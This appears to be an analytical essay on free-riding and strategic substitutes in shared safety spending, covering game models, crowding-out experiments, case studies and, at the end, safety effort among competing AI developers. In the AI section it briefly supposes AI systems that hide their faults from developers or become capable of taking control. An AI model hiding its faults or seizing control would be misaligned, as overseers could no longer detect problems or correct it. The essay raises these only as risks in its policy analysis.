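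Firms and governments probably feel less warm glow than people who give to charity, so the objection is weaker for safety. But private benefits and rising unit costs can keep smaller parties in a large group contributing, just as they keep a firm contributing behind a very high embankment, although the smaller parties' shares may be tiny.

### The advantage of moving first

So far, neither party could commit before the other decided. If the firm with 100 to lose moves first and commits to buying nothing, the firm with 50 to lose buys the 3.91 units it would want on its own, and the risk doubles from 1% to 2%.

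| Who commits first | Effort, firm losing 100 | Effort, firm losing 50 | Risk | Total cost, firm losing 100 | Total cost, firm losing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.61 | 0 | 1% | 5.61 | 0.50 |
| Firm losing 50 | 4.61 | 0 | 1% | 5.61 | 0.50 |
| Firm losing 100 | 0 | 3.91 | 2% | 2.00 | 4.91 |

The larger firm accepts twice the risk because doing so saves 4.61 in spending and adds only 1 to its expected loss. Varian proves that when safety depends on the sum of the parties' efforts, they never produce more safety by moving in turn than by moving simultaneously, and may produce less. He therefore recommends that the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first. That party would have contributed nothing anyway, so its commitment does no harm.

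An auction for the right to move first would produce that order here. Moving first instead of second is worth 5.61 - 2.00 = 3.61 to the larger firm and 4.91 - 0.50 = 4.41 to the smaller one. The smaller firm would bid more because it can free-ride on a neighbour that is willing to invest more in safety.

The larger firm gains by committing to zero only if the smaller firm's potential loss is above about 18. If the smaller firm stood to lose only 10, it would leave the risk at 10%, and the larger firm would rather spend 4.61 itself. When the smaller firm's loss is just above 18, the larger firm free-rides, and the risk is about 5.6% instead of 1%. When the parties are very unequal, the order makes no difference, because the larger one pays either way. Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka similarly conclude that when incomes are extremely unequal, donors do not care whether they give in turn or at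 the same time.

Equal firms with quadratic cost also do worse overall when they move one after the other. When they move simultaneously, each supplies 1.96 units at a total cost of 3.90, and the risk is 1.96%. If one firm leads, it cuts its effort to 0.74 units, the other increases its effort to 2.83, and the risk rises to 2.83%. The leader's total cost falls to 3.10, while the follower's rises to 6.82. The leader cuts its effort because it knows the follower will replace most of the lost protection, whereas a firm that moves at the same time as its neighbour bears the full loss from each unit it drops.

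All this depends on the leader being unable to reverse its commitment, and a commitment to do nothing is hard to make believable. Once the smaller firm has bought 3.91 units, the larger one would like to add 0.69. If the smaller firm expects this, it can buy nothing and leave the larger firm to pay for all 4.61 units. To make its commitment believable, the larger firm needs to have already sent its engineers away or spent the money on something else. Nosenzo and Sefton (2012) found that laboratory players who could choose when to contribute tended to wait, and avoided the order of moves that lowers total contributions in Varian's model.

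When efforts are complements, the first mover instead has an incentive to do more. In the example of the two firms whose valves can each flood both plants, effort costs 20 per unit. If the firms move simultaneously, each supplies 1.29 units in the better equilibrium, and the risk is 48%. If one firm moves first, it supplies 1.61 units because it knows the other will do more in response. The other then supplies 1.39 units, and the risk falls to 40%.

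### Acting alone before negotiations

A first mover may also want to do more than its own interest requires. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied a country that cuts its emissions unilaterally out of concern for others as well as itself. If countries decide separately, the other country pollutes more in response, so total emissions fall by less than the first country's cut. If the countries negotiate, total emissions may rise.

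Negotiation can produce this result in the embankment example. With quadratic cost and equal stakes, each firm's total cost is 3.90 when they act separately and would be 3.64 if they agreed on the joint optimum of 2.24 units each. Both would sign such an agreement, and the risk would fall from 1.96% to 1.12%.

Suppose the first firm, hoping to set an example, commits beforehand to one unit more than its 1.96. If the talks fail, the second firm can cut its own effort to 1.34 and face a total cost of 2.25, so it no longer has any reason to sign an agreement that would cost it 3.64. The talks collapse and the risk is 1.34%, which is lower than if the firms had never considered cooperating but higher than under the agreement. A more flexible agreement might survive, but the second firm would insist on doing less under it.

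### Leading by example

People who favour unilateral action often expect others to follow. There are good reasons why others might, but each requires changing an assumption of the model.

One reason is that the leader may know something about the danger that others do not. In the standard model, everyone knows how likely and how costly the flood is. Suppose instead that the second firm expects a flood to cost it 100, but the first firm's surveyor has found that it would cost each firm 1,000. The first firm can announce this, but the second has reason to doubt the announcement because it knows the first gains whenever the second buys more embankment.

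Spending can be more convincing. If the flood would really cost only 100, the first firm could do nothing, let its neighbour buy 4.61 units, and expect to lose 1. Frightening the neighbour into raising the total to 6.91 units would reduce that expected loss to 0.10, a gain of 0.90. The first firm would therefore lose money by spending slightly more than 0.90 on the embankment as a bluff. If it does spend that much, the second firm believes the warning and responds to this spending by buying about 6.01 units instead of 4.61.

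Benjamin Hermalin developed this argument for teams in "Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership" (1998). A leader who knows how worthwhile a project is works harder than she would if everybody knew, because the others are persuaded only when they see her working hard. This partly makes up for the usual shortage of effort. The second firm is still free-riding, though, because it would have bought all 6.91 units if it had learned of the danger from a source it trusted. The leader's effort displaces the follower's as before, while the news raises the total. By contrast, a well-informed firm that does very little may reassure its neighbours that there is not much to fear.

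Leaders can also make safety cheaper for others, for instance by training contractors or publishing a design that works. So far, each party's unit cost has been fixed. Suppose instead that the first firm's initial unit also halves the second firm's unit cost, from 1 to 0.5. The second firm then wants a total of ln 200 = 5.30 units and supplies 4.30 of them. Without the saving it would have supplied 3.61, so the offset falls from 1 to 0.31. The second firm would supply more than the 4.61 units it would have supplied alone only if its unit cost fell below 0.37. This is because the leader's unit cuts the flood risk to 37% of its former level, and the follower's unit cost must fall by a larger proportion to outweigh that. A smaller saving still makes everyone safer, but the follower does less than it would have done alone, whereas advocates of leadership usually have in mind followers who do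 more.

The remaining argument drops the assumption that parties care only about their own costs. Some people reward contributors and punish non-contributors, even at a cost to themselves. If the firm losing 100 commits to buying nothing, a resentful neighbour might buy only 2.5 units instead of 3.91. That would raise the neighbour's total cost by 1.69, but the first firm would face an expected loss of 8.21, more than its total cost of 5.61 if it bought everything itself. If it expected this reaction, it would not make that commitment. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) reports an experiment in which some late contributors punished low early contributions in this way, and early contributors gave more than they otherwise would have. Total contributions were still lower than when the players moved simultaneously.

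Reciprocity seems easier to expect from people who know each other than from companies with shareholders. The argument from information does not depend on goodwill, but it works only while the leader knows something the others don't. If the others already understand the danger, the leader has to rely on one of the other two arguments.

### Safety that accumulates

Most of these models allow each party one decision, but an embankment grows over many years. *The Free Rider Problem: A Dynamic Analysis* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2012) studies identical parties who decide every period how much to add to a durable public good that partly wears away between periods. It considers equilibria in which each party's choice depends only on the current amount of the good, which rules out punishing a particular party for its past choices.

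If the parties had only one chance to decide, their total contribution would be what one of them would choose alone, as in the standard model. Over many periods, the result depends heavily on whether parties can take out what they or others have put in. Cuts in pollution are reversible in this sense, because a country can undo an earlier improvement by returning to dirtier technology. Physical structures such as embankments usually are not, because nobody can recover the money spent on them.

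When investment is reversible, many long-run levels are possible, some above and some below what one party would build alone. Adding parties widens the range in both directions, so a larger group may do better or worse than a smaller one. If the parties are very patient, the best level comes close to the joint optimum. Using an earlier model, Chaim Fershtman and Shmuel Nitzan found that a group ends up with less than a single member would build, but Battaglini and colleagues report that later work showed this was the worst of several equilibria.

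When investment is irreversible and the stock wears away very slowly, the range of possible levels shrinks to one, the highest that was possible with reversible investment. With reversible investment, a party holds back because others may respond to its contribution by investing less or even withdrawing some of the stock. If nobody can withdraw anything, a party can add to the stock without fear that others will run it down. This also makes investment more attractive when the stock is low, so the parties build more from the start.

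An embankment that lasts for generations is close to this favourable case, while a patrol that the firms can dismiss at the end of any month is closer to the reversible one. Patience matters in both cases, and even with an irreversible investment that hardly wears away, the long-run level approaches the joint optimum only if the parties give enough weight to the future. Reaching it may also take time. In the model, the stock of a reversible good can overshoot and fall back, or rise and fall indefinitely.

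## Evidence on whether others cut back

Evidence of strategic substitutes is stronger when it measures how one party's safety effort changes in response to a change in another's. A firm's low spending on safety is poor evidence, since the firm may have little to lose, face high costs or underestimate the danger.

Causes are hard to establish because a single event often changes both parties' safety effort. In the embankment example with quadratic costs, each firm supplies 1.96 units against a flood that would cost it 100. Suppose both firms install new machinery and now stand to lose 200 each. Each firm then supplies 2.24 units, less than the 2.44 it would have supplied if its neighbour had stayed at 1.96. Each firm's increase therefore makes the other's smaller, but someone who saw only the two safety budgets rise together might conclude that the firms encourage each other.

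Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see free-riding where there is none. If a government steps in where private effort is already failing, public effort will rise as private effort falls, even though the government didn't cause the decline.

Researchers can avoid both problems by studying a change that directly affects only one party. The lender's requirement that one firm add a unit of embankment was such a change, because the other firm's losses and costs stayed the same. Experimenters can create these changes, but researchers who study real firms, donors or armies have to look for them.

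### Taxes in the laboratory

The most precise measurements come from games about money rather than safety. Economists call it crowding out when people give less because the government gives more. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested for this with 108 economics students, who played 20 rounds in groups of three and changed groups every four rounds. Each student had seven tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund.

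The students saw a table of what they would earn from every combination of choices. The payoffs made their contributions strategic substitutes. A student earned the most by giving six tokens if the other two gave nothing, four if they gave a total of four, and three if they gave a total of six. In equilibrium each student gives three tokens, although all three would earn more if each gave six.

In another version of the game, a tax took two tokens from each student and put them into the fund before anyone chose how much to give. The equilibrium total stayed the same, so students who cared only about their earnings should have cut their voluntary contributions from three tokens to one. Untaxed students contributed 2.78 tokens on average, and taxed students contributed 3.35 including the tax. The two-token tax raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens, so students offset 71.5% of it by giving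 less voluntarily. In the last round before each change of groups, when goodwill could no longer benefit them later, they offset 84%.

Part of the remaining gap may arise because taxed students had to contribute at least two tokens in total, whereas about 16% of untaxed choices were zero or one. Raising those choices to two would lift the untaxed average to about 3.03 and close nearly half of the gap. But taxed students also contributed four or more tokens more often (39% of the time, compared with 26% for untaxed students), which the two-token minimum doesn't explain. Andreoni suggested that generous students felt safer giving when they knew that the others had to give something.

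Later experiments found somewhat more crowding-out. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* (Chan, Godby and colleagues, 1998) used two levels of tax, changed the groups every round and allowed for the floor in its analysis. It could not reject complete crowding-out in two of its three comparisons, but did reject it in the one closest to Andreoni's design. *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* (Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, 2004) repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding-out.

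These percentages overstate how strongly a student would respond to other people's effort alone, because the tax also took the student's own tokens, and those compulsory tokens directly replace voluntary ones. If the other two students had chosen to give two more tokens between them, the student's best response would have been to give one fewer. The offset in Andreoni's payoff table is therefore 50%, whereas full crowding-out of the tax would be 100%.

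### Partners who reciprocate

When the extra effort comes from another person rather than a tax, a player has someone to thank or punish, and this reciprocity can counteract the incentive to cut back.

In *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, Potters and Suetens (2009) had 110 students play in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. Each player chose a number from 0 to 28. Some pairs played a game with strategic substitutes and others a game with strategic complements. The two games had the same payoffs in equilibrium and at the joint optimum. When a partner's number rose by one, the number that maximised a player's earnings for that round (the best response) fell by 0.3 under substitutes and rose by 0.3 under complements.

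When choices were strategic substitutes, players responded to a partner's one-unit increase by raising their own choice by about 0.14 units on average in the next round. When choices were strategic complements, they raised it by about 0.31 units. The incentive to cut back roughly halved the tendency to follow a partner's increase, but did not reverse it.

Pairs also cooperated less under substitutes than under complements. On a scale where 0 is the equilibrium and 1 is the joint optimum, they averaged 0.20 under substitutes and 0.45 under complements. About 40% of pairs eventually settled at the joint optimum in each game, but they took 14 rounds to get there under substitutes and 7 under complements. These pairs accounted for most of the reciprocity under substitutes. Among the remaining pairs in that game, players responded to a one-unit rise by their partner with a rise of only 0.06, too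 little to distinguish from no response. In the final round, when players could no longer gain from a partner's goodwill, the average under substitutes fell to -0.26, below the equilibrium.

Whether players know which round is the last affects how the two games compare. Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2016), in *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, ran the same games with 160 students, but with a 90% chance after each round that play would continue. Average choices no longer differed between substitutes and complements. In both games, players again tended to move in the same direction as their partner, though more strongly under complements.

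The version published five years later, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), adds that players under substitutes started out more cooperative. Cooperation was less risky for them, since a player who chose the joint optimum while the partner took full advantage earned 10.71 points under substitutes but only 5.89 under complements. The early lead disappeared because players under complements more readily followed a partner's cooperative moves.

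Even when safety efforts are strategic substitutes, two parties who deal with each other repeatedly and see each other's choices won't necessarily cut back visibly. This gives some reason for optimism about two firms on a river, but less about a hundred, because in a large group a player who cuts back to punish one free-rider also punishes everyone else.

### Games about vaccines and security

Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, studied vaccination, which is closer to a safety decision. They had 269 students play a computer game in 29 groups of eight to ten. In each of 24 rounds, every player decided whether to buy a vaccine against an imaginary influenza. Players lost points for buying the vaccine or falling ill, and exchanged their remaining points for money. After each round, they learned how many others had bought the vaccine.

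The incentive to free-ride was strong. In the version with a low risk of infection, an unvaccinated player had an 80% chance of falling ill if nobody took the vaccine, but only a 10% chance if a fifth of the group did. The vaccine halved both the chance of infection and the points lost to it. For a player who would lose 100 points from the illness, it was therefore worth 60 points when nobody else took it and 7.5 when a fifth of the group did. At the lower of the two prices, 20 points, a player who cared only about their score would have bought it in the first case but not in the second.

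Actual players responded in the predicted direction, but much less sharply. As the share of others vaccinated in the previous round rose from 0 to 100%, the probability that a player bought the vaccine fell by 19 percentage points. In a group of ten, one extra vaccination made each of the other nine about 2 percentage points less likely to buy the vaccine in the next round, which together offset about 0.19 of a vaccination.

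The experimenters set the price and the risks and allowed for them in the analysis, so neither can explain the result. But they did not control how many people in a group took the vaccine. Besides reacting to what others did, players were more likely to buy the vaccine if they had fallen ill in earlier rounds. In a real epidemic, this response to illness could easily hide free-riding, since a bad season frightens many people at once.

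People may also take high coverage as a sign that vaccination is sensible or expected of them. Galizzi, Lau and colleagues (2022) call this bandwagoning in *Bandwagoning, free-riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions*, and point out that it makes the effect of publicising high coverage ambiguous. A household that hears 80% of its neighbours are vaccinated learns that the danger is lower, but also that they think the vaccine is worth taking.

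Luck also mattered in experiments on interdependent security that Howard Kunreuther and three co-authors published in 2009. Two players each chose whether to invest in protection, and either's failure to invest could harm the other. Players cooperated much less when losses depended on chance than when every choice had a certain outcome. They responded both to what their partner had done and to whether they had just suffered a loss. A player who skips protection after a lucky round may therefore look like a free-rider while paying little attention to the partner's effort.

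### Hidden trackers in cars

A tracker hidden in a car can also protect cars without one, since thieves can't tell which cars have one. Lojack, a small radio device, lets the police find a car after its owner reports it stolen. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) compared theft rates in American cities before and after Lojack became available. They found a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and no appreciable change in other crimes.

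Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three Lojack trackers in central cities prevented about one car theft a year, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The owner and insurer of an equipped car received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Ayres and Levitt concluded that private buyers purchase far too few trackers, because the total benefit of one more in a high-crime area could be up to 15 times its cost.

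These figures show a large benefit to outsiders and a shortage of protection. They do not measure the offset, which would require data on whether car owners bought fewer trackers, locks or alarms as thefts fell. Owners did have an incentive to buy fewer. An average theft cost about $4,000 without a tracker and $1,000 with one, so a tracker saved an uninsured owner about $3,000 if the car was stolen. If other people's trackers cut the yearly risk of theft from 2% to 1%, for example, the expected saving would fall from $60 to $30 a year. But few owners know the local theft rate that precisely, and an insured owner would hardly notice the difference.

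Lojack's introduction in Mexico removed much of its benefit to other car owners. Ford fitted the device to particular new models in some states and advertised which ones had it (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*), so thieves could choose other cars. The published version, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013), estimated that the protected models' theft risk fell by 48%, but that 18% of the avoided thefts moved to the same models in states without Lojack. The 2008 working paper had suggested that most of the thefts moved.

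A hidden tracker gives other owners less reason to protect their cars, but an advertised one, like a visible burglar alarm, could give them more.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Firms in one industry may share a reputation even if their plants are far apart. After a chemical accident, the public may distrust every chemical company, so each company benefits from the others' care. In 1989, the American chemical industry's trade association responded to this distrust by starting a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but the programme initially had no explicit sanctions for those that broke the promise.

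*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether joining the program led companies to pollute less. Pollution fell across the industry, but members improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King and Lenox concluded that opportunism could outweigh the pressure to conform, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without sanctions. Later comparisons of individual plants found similar results. In several, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9% relative to other plants, while the average plant was cutting such pollution by 6% a year.

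The Responsible Care result fits free-riding, since a member could benefit from the programme's good name without paying for improvements. It also fits selection, because companies with poor records or expensive problems had the most to gain from joining. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats this adverse selection as a separate challenge from free-riding. To show strategic substitutes, a study would have to find that a company slowed its improvements because other members had sped theirs up. A comparison of members with non-members cannot show this, so Responsible Care is better evidence that a promise alone achieved little than that one firm's effort displaced another's.

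American nuclear power companies, by contrast, responded to the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. The institute sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant, grades the plants, and reports the results to company leaders. The industry's mutual insurer has taken the grades into account when setting premiums. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following two decades.

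As with independent hazards, an accident at any reactor could turn the public and the regulator against all the companies, so each had good reason to care about the others' plants. But the companies also had other reasons to improve, so the improvement does not show that one company's care encouraged another's. The federal regulator tightened its rules after the accident, and a reactor that runs without interruptions earns more. Under inspection, a company that neglected safety also had to answer to its competitors and its insurer. The industry's record does contradict the idea that companies with a shared risk always leave the work to each other.

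### Military allies

NATO defence spending is easier to track because governments publish their budgets every year, but it may not be better evidence of free-riding. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that larger members spent a larger share of their income on defence, which is consistent with free-riding by smaller ones. But the United States also had commitments in Asia and elsewhere, so it might have spent a larger share than Belgium even if neither country had responded to the other.

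A stronger test would use changes in spending and separate the effect of American spending from the effect of a common enemy. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer tried to do this in a 2015 article on the Cold War. They estimated how each smaller ally's military spending changed with American and Soviet spending, and found widespread free-riding. Contrary to Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, the smallest allies did not free-ride more than the others.

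Even this approach has to assume that extra American spending protected the allies. When the United States spent more on the war in Vietnam, a European government may have kept its own budget unchanged because it had no part in that war.

Recent European rearmament is harder still to interpret. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO members agreed to move towards spending 2% of national income on defence, and European budgets began to rise. They rose faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. At the time, the United States was also increasing its presence in Europe, from about 80,000 troops to about 100,000. One would expect European and American efforts to rise together if they were complements, but also if they were substitutes and the common threat had grown.

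By 2025 the American commitment to defend Europe looked weaker. At their June summit in The Hague, the NATO allies set a target of 5% of national income by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and the rest for related spending such as infrastructure. If American protection and European armies are substitutes, Europeans should do more when they expect the United States to do less.

But Russia was still at war in Ukraine, and the American government was openly demanding higher European spending. A government that spends more to keep an ally from leaving is bargaining, whereas under strategic substitutes it spends more because the ally is already doing less. We can't tell these motives apart from the European total, or use it to work out how much European spending a given American reduction would produce. Comparing allies that face a similar danger from Russia but rely on American forces to different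 degrees would be more informative.

### Government grants and private gifts

Research on charities offers many more measurements than research on safety. *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) is a meta-analysis of earlier studies. About two-thirds of the estimates linked higher government support to lower private donations, and the rest linked it to higher donations. The average estimate depended heavily on the method, as the first two rows of the table show.

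| Evidence | Change in private giving for each extra $1 from government |
|---|---|
| Experiments, average | Falls by $0.64 |
| Non-experimental studies, average | Rises by $0.06 |
| More than 8,000 American charities | Falls by about $0.72 |
| More than 13,000 Canadian charities | Falls by close to $1 |
| Applicants for British lottery grants | No full offset, and signs of a rise |

Donors may still give less when the government gives more, even though the average effect in the non-experimental studies is near zero. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, gives the example of a natural disaster, which leads both the government and private donors to send more to the Red Cross. Their gifts then rise together even if each would have given more without the other. A charity's good reputation may likewise attract both kinds of money. Studies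 that don't separate these causes from the effect of the grants themselves will tend to underestimate crowding-out.

The American and Canadian figures come from studies by Andreoni and Abigail Payne that follow individual charities over time. In the American data, reported in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, gifts fell mostly because charities cut their fundraising after receiving a grant. Andreoni's overview attributes about 70% of the fall to this, so any cutback by donors themselves amounts to less than a quarter of each grant dollar. In Canada, people who gave directly gave more after a grant, while income from events such as gala dinners fell.

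A charity that stops fundraising once it has reached its annual target behaves like the firm with linear cost, which also wants a fixed total. The free-rider here is the charity that receives the grant. Many donors may not respond to the grant, because most do not know how much the government gives to the charities they support. A company's safety manager could similarly stop pressing the board for money after a neighbour improved the shared defences, but the charity data don't show how often managers do this.

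Britain's National Lottery provides a cleaner comparison. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied over 5,000 applications for large grants between 2002 and 2005. Panels scored the applications, but sometimes funded a charity with a slightly lower score than one they rejected. The researchers compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants changed. Grants raised total income, with signs of additional money from other sources, especially at charities with incomes below £1 million a year. The effect lasted well beyond the year of the grant.

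Two features of the lottery's grants may explain why they attracted more money. A small charity that wins a competitive grant can show donors that somebody has checked its work. The grants also usually paid for new activities, so the charity still needed its old income for existing ones. A government that took over part of an existing service would be more like a neighbour who builds part of the same embankment.

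Comparisons across whole countries or states give equally mixed results. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reviews several. Private contributions to education fell by 8% in American states that used lottery revenue for education. In 24 rich countries between 1981 and 2000, people became less likely to volunteer as public social spending rose. In a separate comparison of 19 countries, donations were higher where government spending was higher. But countries differ in religion, culture and wealth, which can affect both taxes and giving. The study of 24 countries reduced that problem by following the same countries over time.

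### How large the offset is

In laboratory games about money, players offset most of a compulsory contribution. Estimates range from about 70% to nearly all of it in Andreoni's design, and the average across experiments is 64 cents per dollar. The response to another person's voluntary effort can be far weaker. It was about 0.19 in the vaccination game, and players in the two-person games tended to match their partner's effort rather than offset it. Outside the laboratory, the more careful estimates for charities range from a nearly full offset to a small rise in other income.

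People cut back less in the field than in the laboratory partly because they cannot respond to effort they have not noticed. Andreoni's students could see the payoffs and learned the others' total contribution after every round. A donor rarely knows the size of a government grant, and a firm may know little about its neighbour's safety budget.

Laboratory games also remove motives that keep people giving. Andreoni left out sympathy, social pressure and attachment to a cause to make complete crowding-out as likely as possible. Field studies include these motives, but they also include common causes that make efforts rise together, so they probably understate how much people would cut back if nothing else changed. A low field estimate may reflect real reluctance to free-ride, common causes, or both.

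The offset also depends on the size of the private effort. In the laboratory, students would have given about three tokens without the tax, so they could cancel the entire two-token tax by giving less. Churches in the New Deal era had far less giving to withdraw for each dollar of relief, which kept their offset per dollar small.

This evidence does not establish a standard figure for safety. For two well-informed firms that share an embankment, the slope of the best response is a reasonable first estimate of the cutback, though reciprocity or concern for reputation would usually make the actual cutback smaller. It is likely to be closer to that estimate when the extra protection comes from an impersonal rule than when it comes from a partner who can return a favour. Most of the estimates here are below 1 and none is clearly above it, so there is no sign that others cut back by more than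 the amount added.

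## AI developers: free-riding or racing

The companies that build the most capable AI systems share some risks, as the two firms on the river do. If one of them lost control of a powerful system, the damage could reach its competitors and everyone else. Unlike the river firms, AI developers also compete with each other. Money, staff and computing power used for safety can't also be used to make a model more capable, and a developer that falls behind may lose customers and investors.

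One developer's safety effort can therefore affect its rivals in two ways. It changes how much risk the rivals' own safety effort would remove, as in the river example. It may also slow the developer down, which changes what its rivals gain by going faster. People who expect free-riding are mostly thinking about the shared risk, and those who expect a race are mostly thinking about the competition.

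### Safety methods that anyone can use

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) applies the standard theory of public goods to AI and argues that companies and countries may undersupply safety because they can free-ride on each other. A state with enough at stake might still supply safety regardless of what the others did, just as a firm with more to lose from a flood might build the whole embankment itself.

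The case that safety efforts are strategic substitutes is clearest for published research. If one company publishes a good test for deceptive behaviour in AI models, a rival that was about to develop its own test has little reason to continue. Often only the best available method matters, which makes this a best-shot problem. One company's success can then end its rivals' research on the same question.

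Using a published test still takes computing power and staff time, and a bad result may delay a product. A company that would never have paid to invent the test may still pay to run it, so publication can reduce rivals' spending on research and raise their spending on safeguards. In the embankment example, the leading firm's first unit similarly made later units cheaper for its neighbour.

Some people in AI safety worry that developers will adopt published safety methods unevenly. Reckless companies would ignore the methods and pull ahead of cautious ones, which would slow down to apply them. The reckless companies would then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research. More safety research could therefore leave a more reckless company in the lead unless governments made every developer apply it. This argument depends on the methods slowing development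 enough to change who leads. Leading companies with different attitudes to safety have so far had similar capabilities, which suggests that the slowdown has been modest, although stricter methods could cause a larger one.

Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also advance capabilities. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects and also easier to sell. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to invent the technique and keep it secret, so rivals may not be able to free-ride on it.

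### Outside work that replaces company work

According to one argument, some of the AI safety work done by charities, universities and independent researchers changes very little, because companies already have commercial reasons to invest in safety. A model that misbehaves can damage a company's brand and lead to lawsuits and regulation. The company will therefore fund safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. If outsiders do safety work that the company would have funded, the company can stop funding that work.

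Suppose a company would fund ten safety projects, and an outside group completes three of them at no charge. The company funds the other seven, so the total is still ten and the offset is 1, meaning each outside project replaces one the company would have funded. The company saves the cost of three projects and may spend that money on capabilities. If the outside group publishes its results, every company that can use them saves money in the same way.

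The argument applies only to work with commercial value. Research on dangers that would appear only in far more capable systems does little for this year's sales, so companies have no budget for it that outside work could displace. Even when a company would have done the work, it can matter who does it, because a researcher who worries about catastrophe may look for the cause of a problem, while a team under commercial pressure may settle for a better test score. Companies may also fund some safety work for reasons other than profit. Their safety budgets are small, so the money that outside work frees up for capabilities is probably a minor concern.

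Nobody seems to have measured how much companies cut their own safety research when outside groups do more. Many donors don't give less when the government funds a charity because they don't know about the grant, but a company's safety researchers read the same papers as everyone else in the field. That is some reason to expect companies to cut back more than donors do when outsiders publish work the companies want. An outside group could reduce this effect by choosing projects that no company would fund.

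Safety work might also displace later effort by making AI look safer than it is. Minor incidents alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety effort. Incidents then become rarer, people worry less and effort falls again. On this view, work that prevents visible incidents replaces effort that the incidents would have prompted. Such work might even do harm while AI systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, because it could prevent an incident that would have led to a treaty or a strict law.

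There are good reasons to doubt that companies should hold back safeguards so that a large accident can serve as a warning. Small incidents might prompt quick repairs that prevent the large one. Governments may react too late, too little or too much. Nobody knows exactly when systems will become dangerous enough to need the safeguards, or how long it would take to install them. The accident at Three Mile Island changed the nuclear industry's safety effort, but it's hard to infer from one case how AI companies and governments would respond to a series of smaller incidents.

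Developers who adjust their safety effort in response to visible problems may misjudge the real danger. They would do too little if a system hid its faults, and once a system was capable of taking control, the next failure might come too late to serve as a warning. When one developer works on problems that produce no early incidents, this doesn't lead others to cut their effort in the same way, because it doesn't make the warning signs rarer.

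### How a race changes the response

When developers race to finish first, one that skips a month of testing gains a month on its rivals, and they may skip tests to catch up. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race in 2016. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, credits their model with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives.

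*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a later model that lets us work out the response. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. With two developers, the first one's chance of winning the race, q, is its performance divided by the sum of both developers' performance. The winner receives a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and each developer loses d if there is one.

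Let S be the probability that the first developer's system causes no disaster, and T the same probability for the second. If either developer can cause the disaster, whoever wins, there is no disaster with probability S · T. The first developer's payoff is then

S · T · q - (1 - S · T) · d - spending = S · T · (q + d) - d - spending

If both developers' performance is fixed, q doesn't change, and a small increase in S is worth T · (q + d) per unit. This value rises with T, so the developers' safety efforts are strategic complements, as they were for the two valves.

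If only the winner can cause a disaster, the payoff becomes

S · q · (1 + d) + T · (1 - q) · d - d - spending

A small increase in S is now worth q · (1 + d) per unit, which doesn't depend on T. The first developer's safety matters only if that developer wins, in which case the second developer's safety no longer matters. With performance fixed, neither developer has a reason to respond to the other's safety effort. Jensen and colleagues don't state these two results, but both follow from their payoffs.

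Developers can also change their performance, and a rival's safety affects how much they want to win. The table assumes that two developers are level in the race, the loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize, and the first developer's system has an 80% chance of being safe. It shows the value to the first developer of one more percentage point, in hundredths of the prize.

| | Rival safe with probability 50% | Rival safe with probability 90% |
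|---|---|---|
| Either can cause disaster: one point of own safety | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Either can cause disaster: one point of winning chance | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Only the winner can: one point of own safety | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the winner can: one point of winning chance | 1.10 | 0.70 |

When either developer can cause the disaster, a safer rival makes the prize more likely to survive, which gives a developer more reason both to invest in safety and to race. When only the winner can cause it, a safer rival makes losing less dangerous, so a developer has less reason to race, but its reason to invest in safety doesn't change.

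A rival may also give up speed for safety, and the other developer's response depends on who is ahead. A small improvement in performance raises a developer's chance of winning most when the two are level. If the leader's performance falls from 3 to 2 while the other's stays at 1, the developer behind gains chances of winning at a rate of 0.22 per unit of performance instead of 0.19, so it has more reason to hurry. If the developer behind slows down instead, the leader has less reason to hurry. A leader that slows down to set an example may therefore encourage the developer behind it to catch up, at least in this model.

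### Helping one developer

Jensen and colleagues used their model to study what happens when a third party, such as a government or a cloud provider, makes computing power cheaper for one developer. A small subsidy can raise the risk, because the developer spends part of the saving on performance, and in the model higher performance can make a system harder to keep safe. A large enough subsidy drives the risk towards zero, because the rival can hardly compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety.

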